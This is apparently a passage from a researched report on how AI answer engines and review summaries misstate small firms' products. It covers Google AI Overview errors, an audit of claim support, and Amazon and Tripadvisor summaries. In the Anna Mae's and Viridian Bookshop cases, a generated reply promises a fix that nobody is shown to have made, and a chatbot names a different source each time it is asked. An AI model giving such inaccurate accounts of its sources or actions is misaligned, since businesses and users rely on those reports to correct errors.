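Google defends errors in its AI overviews first by pointing to the source of the information. In June 2026, after a Munich court held it liable for overviews that falsely tied two publishers to scams, Google said that overviews "are designed to reflect the information that exists on the web", according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) says the company designed overviews to show only information that good web results support, with links for readers who want to go further. The company's help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, warns that overviews "can and will make mistakes" and tells users to check important information in more than one place.

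If an overview repeats an error that other people published, those people may be better placed to correct it. Economists who study law call the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost the least-cost avoider, and many argue that this party should be responsible for preventing it. *A Law & Economics Approach to Social-Media Regulation*, a paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that users are usually the least-cost avoiders of harms on social media, though platforms sometimes are.

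A small producer has an advantage over Google here because it knows its own product. The workshop knows that it redesigned its burner in March and can update its website in a few minutes. Google would have to discover such changes at millions of firms. In its guide for website owners, Google advises checking pages for factual errors and updating them when information changes. It also recommends Merchant Center, where shops upload product data, and Business Profiles, where firms manage the details Google displays about them. MarTech's *Google adds AI shopping insights to Merchant Center* reports that Google will flag missing details such as colour and material, which should make some gaps easier to find.

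Some invented figures show when this argument works. Suppose an engine could prevent every false statement about a firm by spending 20 euros a year on checks, and that without checks 2% of firms would have one false statement made about them each year. Checking every firm then costs 1,000 euros per error prevented. If the affected firm can fix the error itself for 100 euros, leaving corrections to firms costs a tenth as much. But suppose the firm's correction works only half the time and an uncorrected error costs it 5,000 euros in lost sales. Each error then costs the firm 2,600 euros on average, so checking by the engine is cheaper.

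Whether a correction works depends largely on where the error came from. If the workshop's own page still describes the old burner, updating it may be enough, although Google's *AI features and your website* says Google's software can take several days to several months to revisit a page. Owners can request an earlier visit. If the error comes from an old forum complaint, the workshop cannot edit the complaint. It can only publish newer information and hope the engine retrieves it. Google also lets owners withhold their sites from its AI features, but doing so would remove the workshop's own account of the stove and leave the complaint in place.

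Sometimes no page contains the error. The Munich court found that none of the linked sources connected the publishers to the dubious companies named in the overviews, so the publishers had nothing to correct at the source. For the 11% of claims that Xu and colleagues could not find in the cited pages, the engine's operator is also better placed than the producer to catch errors, because it has both the generated sentence and the pages and can compare them before anyone reads the answer. In these cases, the cheapest-avoider principle favors correction by the operator rather than at the source. *Holding Amazon Liable as a Seller of Defective Goods*, by the law professor Catherine Sharkey, applies the principle to Amazon's responsibility for dangerous goods and describes Amazon as the "cheapest cost avoider". An ICLE white paper notes that the law sometimes holds intermediaries accountable on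 this ground, even when someone else caused the harm.

The engine's operator could also wait for a complaint and then check only the disputed statement. The producer would supply what it knows about the facts, and the operator would not have to verify millions of firms that have no problem. But the producer would still have to discover the error, and an operator that feared liability might remove accurate criticism as well as false claims. Google accepts feedback on individual overviews, but its May 2024 blog post *AI Overviews* says the company prefers updates that improve many searches at once to fixes for individual searches. That approach is better suited to a misreading that affects many searches than to a false sentence about one stove model.

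The same post discusses "data voids", subjects on which the web has little good information. Its example is the question "How many rocks should I eat?", which almost nobody had seriously answered. An overview repeated a satirical article that a geological software company had republished, and linked to it correctly. A little-known product can leave a similar void, in which one odd page supplies the whole answer. Google has since tried to show fewer overviews on such subjects. This protects small producers from some errors, but it also removes a quick way to inspect products that was supposed to help buyers find those producers.

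### What to compare answer engines with

Defenders also object to judging answer engines against perfect information, which buyers never had. Reviewers make mistakes and sometimes lie, search rankings can put an outdated page first, and journalists get facts wrong. In the car experiment, even users of conventional search chose wrongly on about 8% of routine pairs. After the Munich ruling, Google said that overviews can miss context or misread pages, "as is the case with all search features" (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*).

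Printed directories also made mistakes about small firms. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a 1983 American case in which a phone book printed a car repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". The case is in the law books because the shop could hold the publisher liable. A fair comparison between directories and AI answer engines has to include what happened after a mistake as well as how often mistakes occurred.

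The measured benefit of an AI tool can depend considerably on what it is compared with. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised experiments on an online retail platform whose sellers are mostly small businesses. A chatbot that answered questions before purchase raised sales by up to 16.3%, but shoppers in the comparison group had no live help. Improvements to search and product descriptions, where the platform already had working methods, raised sales by about 2–3%. Return rates and customer ratings did not worsen, which suggests that the extra purchases were not mistakes. The gains often looked larger for small and new sellers, but the estimates were too imprecise to confirm this.

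In a 2024 post, Google said that its AI overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the short extracts from web pages that it displays above ordinary results. The post gave no accuracy figure for either. The comparison is also narrow, because a buyer choosing a stove might otherwise have read several reviews rather than a snippet.

An answer engine that makes mistakes can help a workshop nobody has heard of and hurt one that already has a following among careful buyers. Suppose the buyer from the earlier example, who knows a famous stove worth 0.7, would value the workshop's stove at 0.9. When inspection costs 0.08, this buyer never inspects the workshop's stove, so even perfectly accurate reviews bring the workshop no sales from such buyers. With summaries that cost 0.02 to read and are right nine times in ten, the workshop wins at least nine in ten of them. But among people who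 would have inspected the stove carefully anyway, the workshop can lose up to one sale in ten because of the same summaries.

### The factual questions in dispute

Much of the disagreement between critics and defenders turns on facts that researchers can measure:

- How often do answers misstate a product, and does this happen more often when the web has few pages about it?
- Do most errors come from faulty pages, which someone could correct, or does the engine introduce them?
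- Does a review summary preserve what reviewers said, including a serious complaint that only a few of them made?
- When summaries save buyers effort, do they consider more products and end up with better ones, or do they accept the first recommendation?
- If fewer people visit a producer's site, do the remaining visitors and any new buyers make up for the loss?
- Do answer engines recommend little-known producers more often than search results and shops do?
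- When a producer finds an error, how long does it take to get the answer changed, what does that cost, and does the error come back?

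## How generated answers misstate products

A false statement about a product can enter a generated answer at several stages. The engine may retrieve an outdated page, or a page about another firm with the same name. The language model may leave out a condition that qualified a statement on the page. If the pages don't cover the point, the model may guess, and wrongly say that the product has or lacks a feature. A producer's options depend on the source of the error, because it can update its own outdated pages but can't edit the model's guesses.

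### Invented and denied features

Soundslice is a website that turns photographs of sheet music into digital scores, which people can play back, edit and practise with. In *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, Holovaty (2025) describes checking the site's error logs for bad scans and finding that some users were uploading screenshots of ChatGPT conversations. The screenshots showed ASCII tablature, a basic guitar notation typed with keyboard characters, in which lines stand for strings and numbers for frets.

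The scanner could not read this notation, and according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Hallucinated a Feature, Forcing Human Developers to Add It*, the site had never advertised that it could. Holovaty was puzzled for weeks, until he tried ChatGPT himself and found it producing tablature with instructions to open a Soundslice account and import the tablature to hear it played.

New users therefore arrived with a false expectation, and Holovaty felt this made the company look bad. The company could have posted notices across the site telling people to ignore ChatGPT. Instead, it built an importer for ASCII tablature, which had been near the bottom of his list for 2025, and changed the scanner's wording to mention it. Holovaty was glad to add a useful tool but uneasy about the reason, and he wondered whether firms should build features in response to misinformation.

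Soundslice was lucky in two ways. It could build the invented feature, whereas a stove maker cannot add a second fuel to stoves it has already sold. Failed uploads also left a record that led Holovaty to the cause. A stove maker would probably learn of an invented feature through returns and complaints, and only from buyers.

A Mac developer encountered the opposite error. Key Discussions' *Google AI Overviews and ChatGPT can get it wrong* (2025) reports six small tests involving the developer's own app, CurrentKey Stats. The app had recently become able to show a custom picture in the menu bar, the strip along the top of a Mac's screen. Google's AI Overview for a search about this feature said that it did not exist, although the app appeared on the second and fourth pages of ordinary results.

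The model most likely generated the denial because the pages behind the overview did not mention the feature. But the lack of any mention of an app in a handful of pages is weak evidence that none exists. This error is especially likely with new features because few pages describe them yet, and a new feature may be the main reason to choose a small firm's product.

The same tests suggest that retrieving web pages can prevent a bad guess. Without web search, ChatGPT described CurrentKey Stats as a tool for collecting statistics on keystrokes, which made it sound like spyware. The app mainly lets people label and switch between separate desktops. The developer suspected that the model had guessed from the name. When the developer turned on web search, ChatGPT described the app accurately and linked to three sources.

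The developer counted five of the six answers as failures. Only two were plainly false. Two others recommended apps that could not do the job, and one left out the app's main function. The developer chose the questions and judged the answers, so the count is weak evidence of how often such errors occur.

A Google AI Overview was also wrong about Feature Upvote's API. An API lets other software connect to a product, and some business customers will not buy a product without one. Semrush's *How Feature Upvote fixed Google's wrong AI Overview answer* reports that the firm got the answer corrected within days. Semrush sells tools for improving how brands appear in AI answers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that such corrections work.

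### Facts about the wrong firm

In July 2026, customers of Anna Mae's Bakery and Restaurant in Millbank, Ontario, began asking staff whether it was closing. It was staying open, but an Illinois bakery also called Anna Mae's had just announced that it was closing. CTV News' *Anna Mae's Bakery and Restaurant not closing despite AI rumours* reports that on July 18 the Ontario owner, Amanda Herrfort, received a screenshot of a Google AI answer that gave July 31 as her business's closing date.

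Herrfort typed a correction into Google's AI search, and the reply promised a fix. The results later appeared to be correct, though it is unclear whether her message contributed. The reply was itself generated, so it does not show that anyone at Google read her complaint. PPC Land's *Google AI Overview forces Anna Mae's Bakery to deny fake July 31* (2026) points out that the exchange involved no ticket number, deadline or appeal. Meanwhile, customers kept emailing, calling and walking in to ask about the rumour, even after Herrfort started an online campaign to dispel it.

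Google responded that problems can arise when the web lacks high-quality information on a topic. This is partly right, because a bakery that is staying open has no reason to publish a page saying so, and the only closure notice for an "Anna Mae's" was for one in Illinois. But that notice was accurate. The mistake was applying it to a bakery in Ontario, and more information about that bakery might not have prevented it.

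The Munich and Wolf River lawsuits also involve entity conflation, which can occur even when the names don't match. In April 2025, an overview said that Lily Ray, who works in search marketing, was nine years old after it attributed details about her dog to her.

Generated answers can also burden a firm without criticising it, by confusing it with another company. Glama's *Google's AI Overview Has Been Sending Me the Wrong Customers* (2026) describes six months of angry demands for refunds and cancellations from customers of a company with a similar name. Glama, a small software firm, found no record of these people in its payment system and at first suspected a serious fault in its own software.

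The cause of an error is sometimes unclear. The Viridian Bookshop in Willoughby, Ohio, opened in October 2025. Cleveland Magazine's *Willoughby Bookstore Confronts Google AI Error Claiming It Was Permanently Closed* reports that the following summer, a Google AI overview described the shop as permanently closed and placed it a few doors from its real address. The wrong address might have come from another business nearby or an old listing, but nobody has established the source of the error. When the owner, Chanel Bush, repeatedly asked Google's chatbot for its source, it gave a different one each time.

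Bush already controlled the shop's Google Business Profile, but the overview appeared above it. At least one customer had stayed away because of the error, and Bush blamed the error for a drop in sales. During several weeks of complaints, the answer became correct, then wrong again, and at one point included the claim that the shop had never existed. Supporters posted reviews, bought books, and kept their phones' location switched on while shopping so that Google would register their visits. In September the answers still varied.

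Overviews change so much from day to day that such relapses are unsurprising. Xu and colleagues compared overviews produced by the same query on different days, and only 0.06% of the pairs had identical text. On average, about 16% of the pages cited in a pair appeared in both overviews. The queries were on trending subjects, so news may have changed some of the answers.

These errors now reach people who search for a firm by name as well as those who type a full question. Schwartz (2026) writes in *Google AI Overviews For Brands & Its Reputation Management Issue* that Google often shows overviews for brand names and that they are sometimes unflattering.

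### Old facts and missing conditions

Outdated facts are harder to document because an old opening time looks just like a current one. Map Observer's *Fixing Google AI Overviews Business Hours Errors* (2026) reports that overviews often show outdated hours even for firms with a verified Business Profile, but it names no firm. PPC Land also mentions reports of overviews showing wrong phone numbers when Google's own business listing had the right ones. If these reports are accurate, giving Google correct data does not ensure that an overview will use it.

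The marketing firm NP Digital surveyed people about problems with overviews. According to PPC Land, 51% of the reported problems were inaccurate answers and 21% were outdated information. The survey could count only errors that people had noticed, and someone who stays home because an overview gave the wrong closing time may never learn of the mistake.

An answer can also omit a condition that makes a statement true. Marketing Momentum's podcast episode *Why Google's AI Overview Gets Your Business Wrong* describes an unnamed company with more than 2,000 locations. An AI Overview presented one of the company's services as available at every location at any time. Only a handful of locations offered it, and customers needed a referral. According to the podcast, the company's website left a gap, which the software filled with the most reasonable-sounding answer.

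An answer can do harm by leaving something out, even when every sentence in it is roughly right. In 2024 the Associated Press asked Google which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. According to CTV News, a mycologist who reviewed the overview found it mostly correct but said it lacked information, and that the omission could make someone ill or even kill them. Similarly, an answer about a stove might omit that it is safe only outdoors, even if the maker says so in bold on its own page.

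### Checking overviews against the pages they cite

The audit by Xu and colleagues is the largest measurement of such errors. Their 55,393 queries produced 7,583 overviews. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split each overview into factual claims and reworded them to stand alone. For example, an overview about the American football draft became thirteen claims about its dates, venues and broadcasters. The model then compared each claim with the text of the pages the overview cited, producing 98,020 verdicts.

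| Result of the comparison | Share of claims | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| A cited page states it directly | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Cited pages support it loosely | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m., a time one page gave for the previous year |
| Cited pages disagree about it | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film, though one page dates it to 2023 |
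| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, though a cited page describes a flyby |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS |

In total, 11.0% of the claims were unsupported. For 4.1%, at least one cited page contradicted the claim, and for 7.0% the researchers found nothing about it in the text they could retrieve. (The two figures add up to slightly more than 11.0% because of rounding.)

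Two people checked the model's work by hand. Of the 1,379 claims it had extracted from 100 overviews, 24 were faulty, and it had missed 273 facts. They then reviewed 100 of its verdicts, 20 of each kind, and agreed with 98. In the other two, the model had been too lenient towards the overview.

The 11.0% figure may still be too high. The researchers did not collect text from social media and video sites such as Reddit and YouTube, where people often discuss products. Many of the overviews with unsupported claims cited at least one such page. If those pages supported every claim in question, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some pages, especially weather forecasts, had also changed by the time the researchers collected them.

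In other respects, the audit understates the ways an answer can mislead. It tests whether a cited page supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. An overview passes if it repeats outdated opening hours from an old page or accurately summarises fake reviews. The mushroom answer might also have passed, because the audit checks the claims an overview makes but not whether it omits warnings. Conflation is easier to catch, because the model was instructed to check that each figure or attribute belonged to the right person or thing.

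### From single claims to whole answers

An error rate per claim looks small until one considers how many claims an answer contains. Suppose an overview makes ten claims, each with a 4.1% chance of conflicting with a cited page, and suppose these chances are independent. The probability of at least one conflict is

1 − (1 − 0.041)¹⁰ ≈ 0.34

So about a third of such overviews would contain at least one contradicted claim. Excluding cases where the cited pages disagree with each other lowers the rate per claim to 2.7% and the estimated share of overviews to about 24%.

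However, conflicts within an overview are unlikely to be independent. An engine that confuses two bakeries may get the closing date, the reason for closing and the address all wrong. With ten claims per overview, a 4.1% rate means an average of 0.41 conflicts per overview. Depending on how those conflicts are distributed, the share of overviews containing at least one could range from 4.1%, if every claim in the affected overviews conflicted, to 41%, if no overview had more than one.

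The audit's results show that errors cluster. The typical overview contained twelve claims. If each claim had an independent 11.0% chance of being unsupported, about 25% of such overviews would have support for every claim (0.89¹² ≈ 0.25), but 41.9% of the audited overviews did. Differences in length may explain part of this gap. However, 2.7% of overviews lacked support for more than half their claims, which would almost never happen to a twelve-claim overview if errors were independent. The 34% figure is therefore probably too high, even for the kinds of searches that Xu and colleagues studied.

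Those searches differ greatly from a search for a workshop's stove. The researchers took them from Google's lists of trending queries, and about half concerned sport. Only 158 were about shopping, and these produced 23 overviews. The researchers caution that trending queries may not represent less common ones. A stove from a small workshop may have only four pages written about it, far fewer than a football draft that hundreds of journalists may cover. The error rate for the stove could be much higher, or Google might show an overview less often.

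### Why good sources do not ensure faithful answers

If most errors came from bad pages, Google could reduce them by citing better ones. By one measure, its overviews already cite more credible pages than its ordinary results do. Xu and colleagues used a credibility score from 0 to 1 that combines expert and public ratings of news sites. Pages cited in overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the first page of ordinary results. Social media and other user-generated content made up 14% of the overviews' citations, compared with 41% of the first-page links.

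The advantage in credibility depends partly on the measure. The overviews' sources also scored higher on two other sets of ratings, but a measure based on links between news sites showed no clear difference. All of these scores were designed mainly for news, and many company websites have no score, so the comparison does not show whether overviews choose good sources of product information.

Overviews also cite a broader range of websites than first-page results do. The five most cited sites supplied 20% of overview citations, whereas five sites supplied 47% of first-page links. More than half of the sites cited in overviews appeared only once in 40 days. Obscure sites therefore have some chance of being cited, but an answer can also be based on a page that the product's maker doesn't know exists.

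Even so, Xu and colleagues found that the quality of the sources was largely independent of how accurately overviews represented them. This may be because the most common failure, as the table above shows, was a claim that no cited page mentioned, and better sources do not stop the model from adding such claims. A reliable page can also be about the wrong firm, as the Illinois closure notice was.

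Publishing an accurate page only partly protects a producer. The developer of CurrentKey Stats still recommended publishing more correct information, because there was little else to try.

### Product facts and little-known products

None of the audits described here systematically checks prices, specifications, ingredients or availability against the products themselves. The closest figure comes from the audit by Xu and colleagues, where cited pages supported 85.9% of claims for shopping queries, after the researchers excluded one overview on a changing list of products. That was lower than for almost any other subject; the figure for health was 94.8%. But the audit included so few shopping overviews that a handful of bad ones could account for much of the difference.

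Prices and stock are also hard to audit in this way. If an overview gives a price of 80 euros and the shop's page shows 90 an hour later, the overview may have been wrong, or the shop may have raised the price. Weight and fuel type change less often. The wrong cargo figure in Spatharioti and colleagues' car experiment was also for a fixed property.

Buyers who ask about specific features may be especially likely to receive a generated answer. In the audit, 46 of the 47 queries that began with "does" or "can" produced an overview. Buyers might naturally use these words to ask whether a stove burns petrol or fits a certain pan, and such questions invite a yes or no even when no page contains the answer.

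This evidence also doesn't include a comparison of well-known and obscure products, so it is unclear whether small producers suffer more errors. Some indirect evidence suggests that they do. In 2024, 9to5Google reported that Google listed a shortage of good information among the common causes of errors in overviews, along with misread queries and misread nuances of language. Xu and colleagues noticed that claims tended to have better support on subjects with plenty of authoritative writing. Shopping overviews typically cited ten pages each, and many small products have fewer than ten pages written about them.

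Other evidence points the other way. A generated answer misdescribed a service offered by a company with more than 2,000 locations. CurrentKey Stats had been on sale for six years, had more than 120 ratings and had been covered by bloggers when ChatGPT wrongly described it as a keystroke counter. Google also tries to show fewer overviews where information is scarce, which would protect some obscure products from such errors. The number of small firms among the reported cases doesn't settle the question either, because the owner of a bakery or bookshop who finds a false closing notice has good reason to go to the local press, while a large company may correct an error without telling anyone.

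## Which reviews a summary counts, and how it changes later reviews

A summary can mislead a buyer without containing any false statements, by giving some reviews more weight than others. Unlike a plain average of star ratings, Amazon's review summaries do not count every review equally. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue in *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* that this favours sellers who pay for positive reviews.

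### From reviews to keywords to a paragraph

Along with the summary paragraph, Amazon shows a list of keywords, such as "battery life" or "ease of use". A tick marks a keyword on which opinion is positive, and a minus sign marks one on which it is negative. Zhai and Ching describe three steps behind this display:

1. Conventional machine-learning software searches the reviews for the topics that people mention most often and turns them into keywords.
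2. Further software takes the reviews that mention a keyword and classes each one's opinion of it as positive or negative. It then combines these verdicts into one for the keyword.
3. A small language model writes the paragraph from the keywords and their verdicts.

A review counts once for each keyword it mentions, so a review that mentions none has no effect on the result. Amazon's engineers have said what kind of software does each job, but Amazon has not released the full method. The claim that reviews without keywords are left out is Zhai and Ching's interpretation of published accounts.

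A serious complaint that few buyers make can disappear in the first step. The least common keyword displayed appeared, on average, in 2.3% of reviews for products that Amazon itself sold and 3.4% for other products. If one buyer in a hundred reports that a stove's valve leaks, "leak" will probably not become a keyword.

Sellers have complained that Amazon's review summaries give too much weight to criticism. Value Added Resource's *Amazon AI Reviews Promised Better Buyer Experience, Sellers Say It Hurts Business* quotes a seller of a cosmetic bag. Amazon's summary marked the bag's fabric as negative, although the seller said hundreds of reviewers had praised it.

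### The market for fake reviews

Amazon says it checks every review for signs of faking before publishing it, and its summaries use only reviews from verified purchases. A seller who buys reviews can still meet the verified-purchase requirement. Three researchers, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, observed this trade directly in a study published in 2022. Sellers recruit shoppers through private groups on Facebook and similar sites. The shopper buys the product, leaves a five-star review and gets a full refund, sometimes plus a payment. Because the purchase was real, the review counts as verified.

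Because sellers refund the purchase, a fake review costs them more when the product is more expensive. The founder of Fakespot, a service that checked reviews, said the main buyers of fake reviews were sellers of products priced at about $15–40. A study by He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio found very few fake reviews attacking competitors on Amazon, and almost no manipulation of reviews for products that Amazon itself sells.

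Fortune (2023) cites reports that between 15% and 40% of Amazon reviews are fake. Shoppers who read the reviews themselves may do no better than those who rely on a summary. UCLA Anderson Review describes research by Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li in which people repeatedly trusted products with paid reviews and were suspicious of those with honest reviews.

### How fake praise gains weight

Someone paid to praise a stove they have barely used will probably write that it is sturdy, easy to light and good value, and so will the next paid reviewer. A customer who took the stove up a mountain may write about one windy night. Software that looks for common topics will find more such topics in the paid reviews.

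Zhai and Ching tested this on archived Amazon reviews that earlier researchers had sorted into fake and genuine. Fake reviews averaged 323 characters and genuine ones 237. The fake ones resembled each other more, and their wording was slightly more positive than even genuine five-star reviews. Standard software for grouping texts by theme grouped 50% of the fake reviews with others, compared with 42% of the genuine ones.

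An invented example shows how this affects a summary. Suppose a stove has 100 reviews, each scored from −1 for wholly negative to 1 for wholly positive. Thirty are fake and score 1, and 70 are genuine and average 0.2. The plain average is

(30 × 1 + 70 × 0.2) / 100 = 0.44

Now suppose that 90% of the fake reviews mention a keyword but only 50% of the genuine ones do. The summary then uses 27 fake reviews and 35 genuine ones. If those 35 also average 0.2, the summary's average is

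(27 × 1 + 35 × 0.2) / 62 ≈ 0.55

Fake reviews make up 30% of all reviews but 44% of those the summary uses. The seller needs 30 fake reviews to raise the plain average from 0.2 to 0.44, but only about 17 to raise the summary's average that far.

The size of the effect depends on how much more often fake reviews mention keywords. In the archived reviews, 50% of fake reviews and 42% of genuine ones mention at least one keyword. With those shares, the summary's average in the example would be only 0.47, but they count a review once, however many keywords it mentions. A revised draft from April 2026, *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews* (Zhai and Ching, 2026), uses the keyword lists that Amazon displays and finds 0.40 keywords per fake review and 0.21 per genuine one. Weighting the example by those figures gives an average of 0.56.

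Fake criticism would gain weight in the same way. It may be more common on sites where reviewers do not have to buy anything. In *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) studied more than 13 million reviews posted on Trustpilot in 2023 and 2024. They compared verified reviews, which Trustpilot links to a confirmed transaction or experience, with unverified ones around the dates when OpenAI cut prices or released new models. In the week after these events, unverified reviews became slightly more negative relative to verified ones. New models accounted for most of this shift, which was largest at the firms with the fewest and the most reviews.

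Lerman and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that firms used the new models to attack rivals. But the researchers could not see who or what wrote any review, and the explanation may instead be that Trustpilot's filters catch more fake praise than fake criticism.

The table compares three stoves with the same plain average, under the earlier assumption that 90% of fake reviews and 50% of genuine ones mention a keyword.

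| Seller | Fake reviews | Genuine reviews | Plain average | Summary's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys praise | 30, scoring 1 | 70, averaging 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Has only genuine reviews | None | 100, averaging 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Has a rival who plants complaints | 10, scoring −1 | 90, averaging 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.33 |

The best of these stoves, by its genuine reviews, gets the worst summary.

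### Evidence from Amazon's own summaries

On 29 September 2025, Zhai and Ching collected data on 16,921 Amazon products that appeared in searches for 163 popular terms. Nobody outside the trade knows for certain which reviews are fake, so they relied on three proxies:

- Products that Amazon sells itself, about 30% of the sample, should have few fake reviews.
- Products with a grade of C or lower from RateBud, a commercial site that rates the credibility of Amazon reviews, should have more.
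- In the archived data, they treated a review as fake if it gave five stars, concerned a product whose seller had bought reviews according to earlier research, and came from an account that other research had identified as a fake reviewer's.

Amazon's pages show how many reviews mention each keyword. Products that Amazon sold had 33 keyword mentions per 100 reviews, and other products had 45. Products with low RateBud grades had 74 mentions per 100 reviews, and the rest had 40.

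Suspect products also had slightly more favourable summaries than their star ratings would predict. Zhai and Ching scored each keyword as 1, 0 or −1 and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rate each paragraph from one to five. They compared products on the same page of search results and adjusted for category and ratings. Products sold by Amazon scored 0.04 lower on keywords and 0.07 lower on the paragraph. Products with low RateBud grades scored about 0.05 higher on keywords and 0.11 higher on the paragraph.

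The groups could also differ for reasons other than fake reviews. Amazon chooses what to sell and may prefer established brands, whose customers may write about them differently. The adjustments account for ratings, numbers of reviews and categories, but not for how well known a brand is.

The RateBud comparison has a different weakness. RateBud grades products partly on the quality of their review text, so it may give low grades to products whose reviews repeat the same praise. Products in the suspect group would then have more keyword mentions partly because of how RateBud grades. Also, 1,319 of the 1,888 products in the suspect group had a C, which RateBud calls "good". Zhai and Ching got largely similar results when they counted only grades D to F as suspect.

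They also used price as a check. Sellers who buy reviews have to refund the shopper, so few should buy them for expensive goods. Among products above $100, the differences between Amazon's own products and other sellers' products disappeared, as expected if fake reviews had caused them. But other sellers' expensive products may come from better-known brands than their cheap ones do, which would also narrow the gap.

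According to the April draft, the comparison of keyword mentions assumes that genuine reviews mention keywords equally often, on average, whatever the product. The price check supports this assumption for expensive goods, where nearly all reviews should be genuine. The assumption is less certain for cheap goods. Honest buyers of a $15 phone case have little to discuss besides fit and appearance, so their reviews may also be much alike.

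The comparison of individual reviews is more convincing because, in the April draft, the fake and genuine reviews come from the same products. If some of the supposedly genuine reviews were paid, the true difference would be larger than the measured one.

### Sales of suspect products

Zhai and Ching also examined whether suspect products sold better after Amazon announced its summaries on 14 August 2023. Like Chevalier and Mayzlin, they used sales ranks in place of sales figures, with daily data from 2022 to 2024. Relative to other products, the ranks of products that Amazon sold worsened by about 10% (from 1,000 to about 1,110, for example), while those of products with low RateBud grades improved by about 20% (from 1,000 to about 800). The estimates compare products in the same category and on the same page of search results. The groups' ranks had moved in parallel before the announcement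 and diverged afterwards.

The timing of the data weakens this result. RateBud's grades date from September 2025, after the period in which Zhai and Ching measured sales. A seller who bought reviews in 2024 and sold more as a result would now have a low grade and a better rank, even if summaries had no effect. The sample also leaves out products that no longer appeared in searches in 2025. Classifying products by whether Amazon sold them is safer. Amazon had held the main offer about 80% of the time on products classed as sold by Amazon, and 6% of the time on the others.

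The starting date is also imprecise. Fortune reported that only some mobile shoppers in the United States saw the summaries at first, and O'Sullivan (2023) noted in *Amazon's New AI Tool Will Change the Way We Read Reviews* that Amazon had been testing them since the start of 2023. An imprecise date would normally make a real effect look smaller. But any other change in the second half of 2023 that helped independent sellers and hurt Amazon's own retail business could produce the same pattern.

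Zhai and Ching did not repeat the price check for sales. They reasoned that an expensive product with a fair summary could still lose customers to a cheap rival with a flattering one.

The estimates also look large for such a small difference in tone. If ranks convert to sales roughly as they did for Chevalier and Mayzlin's books, the improvement in rank corresponds to about 15–19% more sales. Luca estimated that a whole extra star on Yelp raised revenue by only 5–9%. A summary at the top of the page may influence people more than a rating does, but a tenth of a star probably doesn't explain all of the increase.

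A better test would compare suspect products that had a summary with similar ones that did not. Wang and Wang have such data in *Does AI-Generated Review Summarization Affect Consumer Purchasing Behavior?* They tracked 3,781 Amazon products from February 2023 to February 2024, as some gained a summary and others did not, and found that summaries increased purchases. Amazon decides which products get a summary, so sellers could not opt in. However, Amazon shows one only when enough reviews mention the same things, and fake reviews make that more likely.

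### What people write after a summary appears

Summaries can also change the reviews that people write afterwards. In November 2023, Tripadvisor placed machine-written summaries above the reviews of some hotels. Expedia had no such summaries, so *The Effect of Review Summary* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared the same 619 hotels in Texas, California and New York on both sites, much as Chevalier and Mayzlin had done with books.

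In the three months after the summaries appeared, the hotels received about 18% fewer reviews per month on Tripadvisor than expected from the comparison with Expedia. The reviews were about 4% shorter, though this estimate is less certain, and their average rating was 0.056 points higher. The number of reviews fell by about 22% at hotels with fewer than four stars, compared with 12% at hotels with four or more.

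The share of strongly negative reviews fell by 1.2 percentage points overall and by 2.1 points at hotels with fewer than four stars, with no clear change at higher-class hotels. Strongly negative reviews declined faster than the rest, but they were a minority of the lost reviews. For example, if 10 of every 100 reviews had been strongly negative, a drop to 82 reviews with a share of 8.8% would remove about three strongly negative reviews and 15 others. The figures therefore do not support Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that the decline in reviews came mainly from strongly negative ones.

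Cheng and colleagues offer two explanations. Some guests may not bother to write a review when the summary already covers what they would have said. Consistent with this, the number of reviews fell more where the summary drew on more reviews or was easier to read. Experienced reviewers cut back the most. Other guests may imitate the summary. Later reviews came closer to it in topic, tone and length, mainly because of inexperienced reviewers, and they contained fewer concrete words. The increases in similarity were slight. For example, the gap in length between a review and the summary shrank by about 12 characters.

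Anyone imitating these summaries would probably write more favourable reviews. In *Soft Deception by Design*, Quan and Shen (2026) scored the summaries and reviews of 905 Tripadvisor hotels from −1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive), using a program that weighs positive words against negative ones. Summaries averaged 0.94 and reviews 0.71. The gap was widest at hotels with low ratings and few reviews.

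Part of that gap may come from the scoring. If nine reviews in ten score 0.9 and the tenth scores −0.9, the average is 0.72. A faithful paragraph that reports general praise and one complaint could score above 0.9, because the program gives long, mostly positive texts scores close to 1. The largest possible gap is also smaller at highly rated hotels, since no text can score more than 1.

*"Word-of-AI" and Matching Quality*, a February 2025 working paper by Cheng, Gao and colleagues, interprets the same event more favorably. It argues that the summaries helped guests choose hotels that suited them. Someone who learns from a summary that a hotel's rooms are noisy books elsewhere and has no noise to complain about. Ratings rose and varied less, and complaints about rooms, noise, value and service declined. The paper finds no sign that guests imitated the summaries, which contradicts the other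 paper. Both interpretations could still be partly right, since some guests may have avoided a bad stay while others had one and did not write about it.

Reviewers elsewhere have reacted differently. *AI Summaries and Online Review Contributions* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied two large Chinese travel sites. After one site introduced summaries of review texts, more people added photographs, and text-only reviews became less predictable. When a summary also covered photographs, more people returned to posting only text, and the photographs others posted became more varied. Zhou and colleagues think people want to add something the summary lacks.

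### The reviews left for the next summary

Tripadvisor told PhocusWire that its summaries draw on reviews from the past 12 months. So a year after a summary first appears, it will draw only on reviews by people who could have read an earlier version of it.

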